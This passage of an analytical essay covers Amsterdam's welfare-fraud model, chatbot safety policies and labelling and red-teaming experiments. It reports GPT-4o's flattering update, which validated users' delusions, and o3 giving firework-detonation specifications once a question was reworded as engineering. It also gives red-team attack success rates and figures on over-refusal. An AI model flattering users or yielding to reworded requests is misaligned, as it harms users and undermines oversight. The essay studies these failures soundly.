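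The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted depended partly on the judgment of the person applying it. Lighthouse Reports' technical audit of the model, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, notes that over half of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

"Investigation-worthy" also covers more than fraud, since an honest applicant with a muddled form could deserve a second look. Officials and journalists still often described Smart Check as a fraud detector. Weerts warns in general that a model built to find benefit fraud may instead predict unintended mistakes, in which case it will not find more fraud however accurate it is. Finding mistakes could still have been useful to Amsterdam, but as with the French score, flagged cases went to enforcement staff rather than to people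 who would help with the form.

### What the city meant by fair

To test for bias, the city had to define equal treatment. It compared the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which is a reasonable measure of how the burden is distributed. It rejected a common alternative, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this reflected efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people.

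The choice matters because the measures can disagree about who is worse off. Lighthouse Reports published the percentages for the city's first model, and these can be converted into numbers per 1,000 applicants:

| First model, per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed cases | 261 | 243 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
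| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the city's measure, with 177 wrongful flags against 137 for Dutch applicants. Yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both can be true because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled investigation-worthy in the data, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. When the rates differ like this, a realistic model cannot equalize every measure at once. And if past suspicion produced some of the difference, none of the figures in the table reliably shows who had made an error.

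The city's measure fits a rights-holder frame, since it counts a wrongful investigation as a harm and compares how often each group suffers it. But it does not measure the total number of wrongful investigations. A model that wrongly flagged the same share of every group would pass, whether that share was 300 of every 1,000 people or three.

### The first test and the correction

The first full test, in May 2022, used applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

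The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had erred in the opposite direction from the first model, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports judged the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 45 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, the non-Western group behaves as if 52.5 of its 100 members were investigation-worthy. Opposite adjustments bring the Western group to the same figure. The model then has little reason to treat a characteristic as suspicious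 merely because it is common among non-Western applicants. (These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.)

On the test data, the method nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the project could continue "because it was fair".

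The city did not try to remove the bias against men. Its correction widened the gap between the two nationality groups in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made results worse for full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city did not see this effect because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

Weerts explains that such corrections are fragile because a gap between groups can come from poor data, biased labels or a real difference in circumstances, and a method that only closes the gap treats all three alike. If the labels are wrong, equal error rates do not ensure that the model selects the right people. None of the 14 Dutch data professionals she interviewed reported using these methods. Several preferred to look for the cause of a gap, and one described using a bias analysis to identify people who needed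 clearer information, so that fewer would make the mistake that led to their selection.

### The pilot

The city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and the results were worse than in the tests. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to turn up a problem. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

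The larger number of flags probably came from a threshold that was too low. Lighthouse Reports suspects this because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications were investigation-worthy, and nothing else differed, a case that scored 0.56 would have odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Among new applicants, those odds would be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, giving about 0.096, which is a probability of just under 9%.

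Under the cost formula used earlier for the benefits office, a threshold of 0.56 means accepting about 0.8 wrongful flags to avoid one missed case, while a threshold of 0.09 means accepting about ten. The city would have moved from the first ratio to the second without anyone deciding to, and raising the threshold would have largely fixed the problem. The real figures will differ, because caseworkers' flags are only a rough guide to how many applications deserve investigation. But the example shows that a system can flag applicants on much weaker evidence than its designers intended, even when their attitude to applicants hasn't changed.

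The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overshot by correcting for a pattern in old investigations that was weaker among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 people from a group with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 44 women and 36 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The same percentage gap among several hundred wrongful flags would be much stronger evidence of bias.

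The city's own account of the pilot is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive about whether the model discriminated.

The two accounts may use different measures. One of the pilot's official goals was to lower the *proportion* of false positives. If the old process had flagged 112 of 1,600 people and been wrong about 60 of them, and the model flagged 160 and was wrong about 80, the share of mistaken flags would have fallen from 54% to 50%, but 20 more people would have been investigated needlessly. The journalists' account deserves somewhat more weight because the journalists published their method and data, while the municipal summary contains no figures. But they depended on the city,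 which ran their tests on its own records to protect privacy and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

The sources disagree about the pilot's design. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' audit says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city with nothing to compare it with. If the audit is right, any claim that the model beat the old method relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

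### Whether to score applicants at all

All of these tests concerned who was wrongly flagged. Months before the first one, the Participation Council had questioned whether the city should score applicants at all. The council, an official advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights "and should be discontinued".

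The council argued that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the system disproportionate, since the city would process everyone's data to find fraud in only about 3% of applications.

The 3% figure is plausible. If caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and found nothing in more than half of those cases, they found a problem with fewer than 3.5%. But the figure does not settle the argument, because a caseworker already read every application and Smart Check would not have subjected honest applicants to a new first screening. The council's argument also applies to the old screening, and its members accepted this. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

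Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the reweighting might make treatment of migrants and non-migrants equal overall but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that officials would struggle to detect this. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk.

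De Zwart also doubted whether a city may use past behavior to judge "future behavior of your citizens that fundamentally you cannot predict". This is a weaker argument against Smart Check, because the model estimated whether a submitted application contained a problem, which an investigator could then check. His point about necessity is stronger, because it holds even if every group has the same error rate.

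| Objection | Who raised it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Age should not count as a risk | Participation Council | Removed it |
| The model processes too much personal data | Participation Council | Cut the number of variables and took more care over data use |
| Non-Western applicants are wrongly flagged more often | The city's own test | Reweighted the training data |
| Bias may remain in combined groups, such as migrant women | De Zwart | Went ahead with the pilot |
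| The city should not score applicants for so little fraud | Participation Council | Went ahead with the pilot |
| Nobody has shown that the model is necessary | De Zwart | Ended the project that month, citing discrimination |

The model changed only in response to objections that a data scientist could answer by deleting a variable or adjusting a weight. The council's main request required someone with authority over welfare policy to reconsider the project. After six months the council stopped taking part. De Koning doubted that it would ever have agreed, and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system.

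That may be true, but it is a poor reason to discount the council's view. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between slower decisions by officials and faster AI decisions that wrongly refused more claims. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. People who received no benefits overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys were not about fraud scores, but they suggest that officials without experience of receiving benefits may misjudge how a system looks to the people it assesses.

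The city's elected council, which might have settled the question, learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development and just before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. By then the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had approved the project. The city had also completed an ethics guide and a national human rights assessment, among other reviews.

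Most of the review began after Amsterdam had chosen machine-learning profiling, so it could leave that choice unexamined. Meuwese and colleagues found that the city had explained its variables and measured bias, and had been more careful than Rotterdam, where a similar model had selected welfare recipients for re-examination. But they could not find out why Amsterdam had chosen profiling, or why it had not considered simpler rules that would be easier to explain. In *The Digital Welfare State*, a 2026 dissertation on Rotterdam, Kersing sees the same gap across Dutch local government. Municipalities took on more welfare work in 2015 with orders to do it more cheaply, and many turned to data systems without asking whether they were needed.

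Weerts's interviews suggest how this happens inside a project. Some of the professionals had little say over the target variable, because their organization had already set it or had no better data. Several thought developers should not have to weigh an algorithm's benefits against unequal treatment, but felt that organizations sometimes left this to them. A team in this position can test how a model treats different groups, but it has no mandate to ask whether the city should be looking for suspicious applicants at all. De Zwart suggested using the data instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

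National law is also part of the explanation. A spokesperson told the journalists that Amsterdam had for years tried to trust residents and avoid punishing honest mistakes, but that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". The city could not give up checking applications, but the law doesn't seem to have required a machine-learning model, since Amsterdam went back to working without one.

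### Why the project ended, and what came back

Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. He later told the council that a pilot with so much bias would have been "very difficult to justify". The council agreed to end the project in April 2024, after a technical briefing on the evaluation.

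openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role and notes that the council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The advisers may well have made politicians more cautious, but the city stopped for the reason that its own tests were designed to detect. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to refine the model. Had the pilot found no difference between groups, the project would probably have continued, and the advisory body's main objection would still have had no answer.

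The case for continuing the pilot was stronger than the headlines suggest. Both the model and the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, so ending the pilot did not free those groups from bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the decision to end it "a bit like no decision", since the city went back to a process that was also biased. Officials could also have adjusted the model's threshold in an afternoon and measured the result, which is much harder to do with a department's habits. But the model had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers, and the city had already spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague thought the money might have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person.

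The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. Those claims predate the pilot, and the entry does not include the pilot's results.

Dutch organizations have kept working on how to test such systems. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a voluntary guideline that 35 organizations, including the tax authority, helped to write. The guideline covers design, bias and effectiveness, and Smart Check had trouble with the last two. Cor Veenman, who worked on the guideline, argues that an algorithm with no bias and no results "also fails its purpose".

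Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. Caseworkers again decide whom to investigate. The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' biases, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

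## Chatbot users as attackers, customers and people at risk

Amsterdam scored its welfare applicants for a single purpose, but a chatbot company has to consider the same user in several ways at once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tries to withhold dangerous help from attackers, keep customers satisfied and notice people in distress, and it often can't tell which kind of user it is dealing with. The first aim reflects a threat frame and the second a customer frame. The third is closest to a rights-holder frame, because the main failure is overlooking someone who needs help, although here the company decides who needs it.

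### Judging what a user intends

Some users are attackers, and a company that planned only for honest users would be negligent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts the company has banned, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose chats revealed a well-resourced covert influence operation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

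For years the usual defence was refusal training, which teaches a model to answer safe requests in full and decline unsafe ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of this method with two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The material is common in fireworks, so an honest technician might ask. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, gave full specifications when the question was worded as an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly.

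Wording is weak evidence for telling an attacker from an engineer. An attacker could get the answer by sounding like an engineer, which is a missed case, while an engineer who phrased the question badly was refused, which is a wrongful flag.

### Judging what an answer would enable

The researchers, all at OpenAI, proposed judging the answer instead of the user. Their method, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the second, the model writes answers to many prompts and training pushes it toward those that earn a higher reward. The reward is

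r = h × s,

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has s = 0, a fully compliant answer has s = 1, and borderline answers fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal.

With invented scores, four possible answers to the fireworks question might compare like this:

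| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with a few borderline details | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The first three rows match what the designers intended. The last shows a weakness of multiplying the scores, because an answer with a small violation can outscore a compliant one if it is much more helpful. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for strict adherence to the policy, but whether the reward achieves this depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline answers.

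GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, declined to give the specifications even when the question was neutrally worded. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. The honest technician therefore gets less help from GPT-5 than from o3. With the new method, the model no longer judges users' motives, but it applies a restriction meant for attackers to everyone who asks.

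OpenAI still considers intent when a user states it. Someone who writes that he wants to blow up a building gets a refusal even if he asks only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This seems right, since a declared plan is much better evidence of intent than awkward phrasing.

To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version, a more realistic but less controlled comparison because those models differ in many ways besides safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers.

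The clearest gains came on "dual-use" requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In the matched pair, the new training made answers to these requests safer, and GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the matched models were equally safe, but the one with the new training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to these prompts, the grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. However, the new model in the matched pair was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think the extra failures were mild.

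Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, drawn at random from the same pool. In the matched pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These ratings are more persuasive than the automated safety grader's scores, because the grader used the same policy that the models had learned.

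### Harmless requests that still meet a refusal

These results provide less evidence about people whom the model wrongly turns away. On the four-point scale, a flat refusal scores 1 and a full answer scores 4. The largest gain in the matched pair, more than a point, was on malicious requests, where a refusal with some safety advice replaced a flat refusal. The gain on harmless requests was small.

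An average score can also hide refusals. If 95 of 100 honest users get a full answer and five get a flat refusal, the average is 3.85, the same as if 15 users get a partial answer and the rest get a full one. Counting refusals would distinguish the two cases, and would be most useful for people whose work involves risky-sounding questions, such as toxicologists.

Another approach, taken in *ALTSTEER* (2026), is to steer refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests are refused. Wrongly refused users would get better replies, but there would be just as many of them.

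In October 2026 OpenAI openly accepted some of these errors. It announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct how an attacker chose or obtained weapons, even when the information is available elsewhere. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if nothing suggests violent intent.

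A historian and a would-be imitator will therefore get the same answer. Both can find the details in a library, so the rule does only modest harm to the historian, but its benefit is also limited.

### The update that users liked

A company also has good reason to regard users as customers. They usually know better than its staff whether an answer helped them, and their complaints often reveal real faults. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed OpenAI the limits of this approach. The model was available to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and the updated version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

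OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

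For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer gets a higher total reward as long as approval has less than a third of the weight. If that weight starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together raise the weight to 0.4, and training starts to favor flattery.

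The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

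The tests that could block a release probably would not have helped. OpenAI writes that these were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though it also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. The trial with users measured satisfaction. Both could miss a man whose delusion the model praised, because he was not attacking anyone and might well have clicked thumbs-up.

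This account shows that user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, but it doesn't prove that the customer frame caused the failure. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the thumbs-up signal from the other changes, and a company that cares about its customers could still test for flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. That may be too strict, since OpenAI could use the signal to find faults and give it little weight in training.

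After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality could now block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

### Users in distress

OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. In September 2025 it started sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It added parental controls that autumn. In October it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians and published estimates of how many users showed signs of trouble.

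The table gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Desired responses in automated tests, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Desired responses in automated tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
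| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers explicit signs of planning or intent. Among 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people a week, which is the strongest argument for treating distress as a central design problem.

The improvements are probably real, but their size is uncertain. OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for the tests, and the automated score measures agreement with OpenAI's guidelines, not what happened to the user afterwards. For psychosis, the clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests showed, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the earlier GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of ratings.

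OpenAI did not publish how often it mistakes an ordinary conversation for a crisis, but it accepts that it must tolerate some false positives to find enough of the people at risk. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, or about seven mistakes for each correct flag.

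Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on what it triggers. Anthropic scans conversations in the consumer app for its chatbot, Claude, and shows a banner with crisis helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. According to Anthropic's protocol, the banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide. A novelist who sees it loses a few seconds, so a low threshold for showing it makes sense.

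Missed cases remain a problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and that no parent received an alert. OpenAI had advertised the alerts as a protection, so parents might have taken the absence of an alert as reassurance.

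### When a company tells the police

OpenAI handles threats to others differently from self-harm. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its current rules. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time.

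For users at risk of self-harm, the same rules mention crisis lines, alerts to parents and a "trusted contact" whom an adult user can choose in advance. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. For minors, however, *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes OpenAI's plan to contact the authorities if a child is in imminent danger and the company cannot reach the parents.

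Anthropic's rules are less specific. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, quotes the company's privacy policy, which lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording could cover self-harm, but Anthropic's protocol for self-harm mentions only helplines and other support.

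| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to others | Notifies police if the risk is imminent and credible | May notify police to prevent serious harm |
| Adult at risk of self-harm | Crisis lines, trusted contact | Crisis banner, encouragement to seek human help |
| Minor at risk of self-harm | Alerts parents, or the authorities as a last resort | Requires users of Claude.ai to be adults |
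| Police request data in an emergency | May disclose if a person could die or be seriously injured | May disclose if physical harm or death is imminent |

The last row shows a limit on the privacy of adults at risk of self-harm. Neither company restricts its emergency exception to danger to others, so the police could obtain a suicidal user's data by asking for it.

There is a good argument for treating a risk of suicide differently from a threat to someone else. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that emergency intervention can itself be dangerous, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear a forced stay in hospital. The cost formula used earlier for the benefits office assumes that a correct decision does no harm, but a police visit can hurt a suicidal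 person even when the company has judged the risk correctly. It may also stop others from confiding in a chatbot. The case for telling the police is stronger when the user threatens someone else, because the potential victim has no say in whether the user seeks help.

OpenAI came under pressure to report more users to the police because it had banned, but not reported, a user who was later linked to an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April 2026. OpenAI published its current rules days later.

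OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable because the replies could show whether he was making a plan or going along with one.

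In September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, and deputies arrested her at home. She later said that she uses AI like a "diary". The reviewers could hardly have ignored the message about the gun, whatever she meant by it. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts this as one of two such referrals within six weeks, and points out that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them.

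A person can also be both dangerous and in danger. Futurism describes a ChatGPT user who believed that his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. Before the killing, he might have looked like someone who needed a doctor, and a rule against referring distress cases to the police could have left his mother unprotected.

OpenAI's newest safeguard has the same problem. Under the October 2026 changes, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence. This makes sense if the user is planning an attack and wants help with it, but it could harm someone who is frightened by their own thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis may amount to abandoning them.

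### How the companies now describe the user

OpenAI expresses more trust in users in its general documents than its safeguards might suggest. In *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, the company writes that it assumes "the very best of our users" but will hold people accountable for misuse. In practice, it trusts users by default while automated systems scan for signs of harmful activity.

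The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now gives more weight to what users want. The October 2026 revision has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It says models should serve what people value, and that people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of it. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, since GPT-4o showed that people can approve of an answer that is bad for them. The other values include harm minimization and care, so the document still covers users who are attackers or at risk.

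Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should by default treat a user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public. When a request could be dangerous, Claude should consider everyone who might plausibly send it and choose the best response for the whole group. Some requests are so risky that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand would use the answer to hurt others, which means accepting 999 wrongful refusals to prevent one misuse. Claude may answer requests that could do little damage even if most of the people asking have bad intentions.

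## Experiments that change only the wording given to labellers and red-teamers

Real cases rarely involve a change to only one thing. The ICE update that removed "release" also changed the flight scores, and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o differed from the previous one in several ways. In an experiment, researchers can change only the wording of a task. They have done this with labels and test scenarios, two of the places where a frame can enter a system.

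### Asking about features or about a rule

Suppose a school wants software that detects breaches of its dress code. It could pay people to note whether the skirt in each photograph is short, and let a program apply the rule. Or it could show them the rule and ask whether the outfit breaks it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) first reported that the two methods give different results, even though the rule depends only on features such as skirt length.

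The researchers wrote four simple rules, each with three forbidden features: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and had 20 online workers label every item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if it had any of them. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

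Workers found fewer violations when they judged the violation themselves. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals that divided the workers in the descriptive condition, the share was 63%.

Some simpler explanations did not account for the gap. It remained when the researchers told the descriptive group what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was healthy. In smaller checks, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did changing whether workers gave their verdict before or after assessing the features.

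Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh errors differently in the two tasks. A mistake about a skirt's length only misdescribes a photograph, while a mistaken verdict could harm somebody. Under the threshold formula from the benefits office example, if both errors seem equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a worker who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short will call it short. If a false accusation seems twice as bad as a missed breach, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, and the same worker will let the skirt pass.

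This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much workers cared about each error. The gap was also largest for meals and dogs, where a wrong verdict seems less likely to hurt someone than a wrong verdict about their clothes or words.

The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. In all four settings, models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate when tested against human verdicts on new items, and they wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

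The same problem could arise in a benefits office where staff tick off risk indicators and a program turns the ticks into suspicion. The system may be harsher than the same staff would be if they had to decide whether a claimant had broken a rule. Amsterdam instead asked its staff to judge whether an application was worth investigating. If people require less evidence when the consequences seem less serious, staff would need less to recommend an investigation than to find someone guilty. Nobody has tested this on caseworkers, however, and invented rules about lunches are quite different from a benefit claim.

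### Later work on labelling

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested the effect of a labelling task's layout by randomly assigning people to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language. Both the labels and the models trained on them differed considerably between versions.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same 3,000 tweets in 12 layouts. The definitions stayed constant, while the layouts differed in details such as whether a model saw one tweet at a time or six. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and layout. Much of that range came from the choice of model, but showing six tweets together also lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Repeating one setup gave nearly the same labels, so a team that tested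 only its own layout would have thought its results were stable.

If a change as neutral as showing six tweets together can move a result by six points, an experiment that compares one suspicious prompt with one supportive prompt cannot attribute a six-point gap to suspicion. Testing a frame therefore requires several versions of each prompt.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) applies a distinction like Balagopalan's to language models. It gives them the same 697 scenarios in two forms, one asking which candidate is most likely to get something and the other asking for a normative judgment. The right answers can differ in an unfair housing market, for example, so a designer who wants a fair decision but asks for a likely one may get an accurate forecast of discrimination.

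### What red-teamers look for

Red-teamers also work from written instructions, which earlier reviews of the practice had not studied separately. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) began with 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. One was to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Some published reports did not describe the instructions.

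The researchers then ran an experiment with automated testers. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named one specific way of causing it.

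The same attacking model, using the same method, produced 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried them all on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, also the same throughout, judged whether each reply gave real help with something harmful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Harm named in the instructions | Least detail | Medium detail | Most detail |
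|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions made attacks less successful for autonomy and physical harm, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. The effect also depended on the target model. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, 13.9% of attacks succeeded with the vaguest instructions on physical harm and about 5% with the more detailed ones. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a grave harm triggers a refusal, which a vaguer request can avoid. A company that asked its testers only about loss of life could therefore judge this model safer than if it had given them vaguer instructions.

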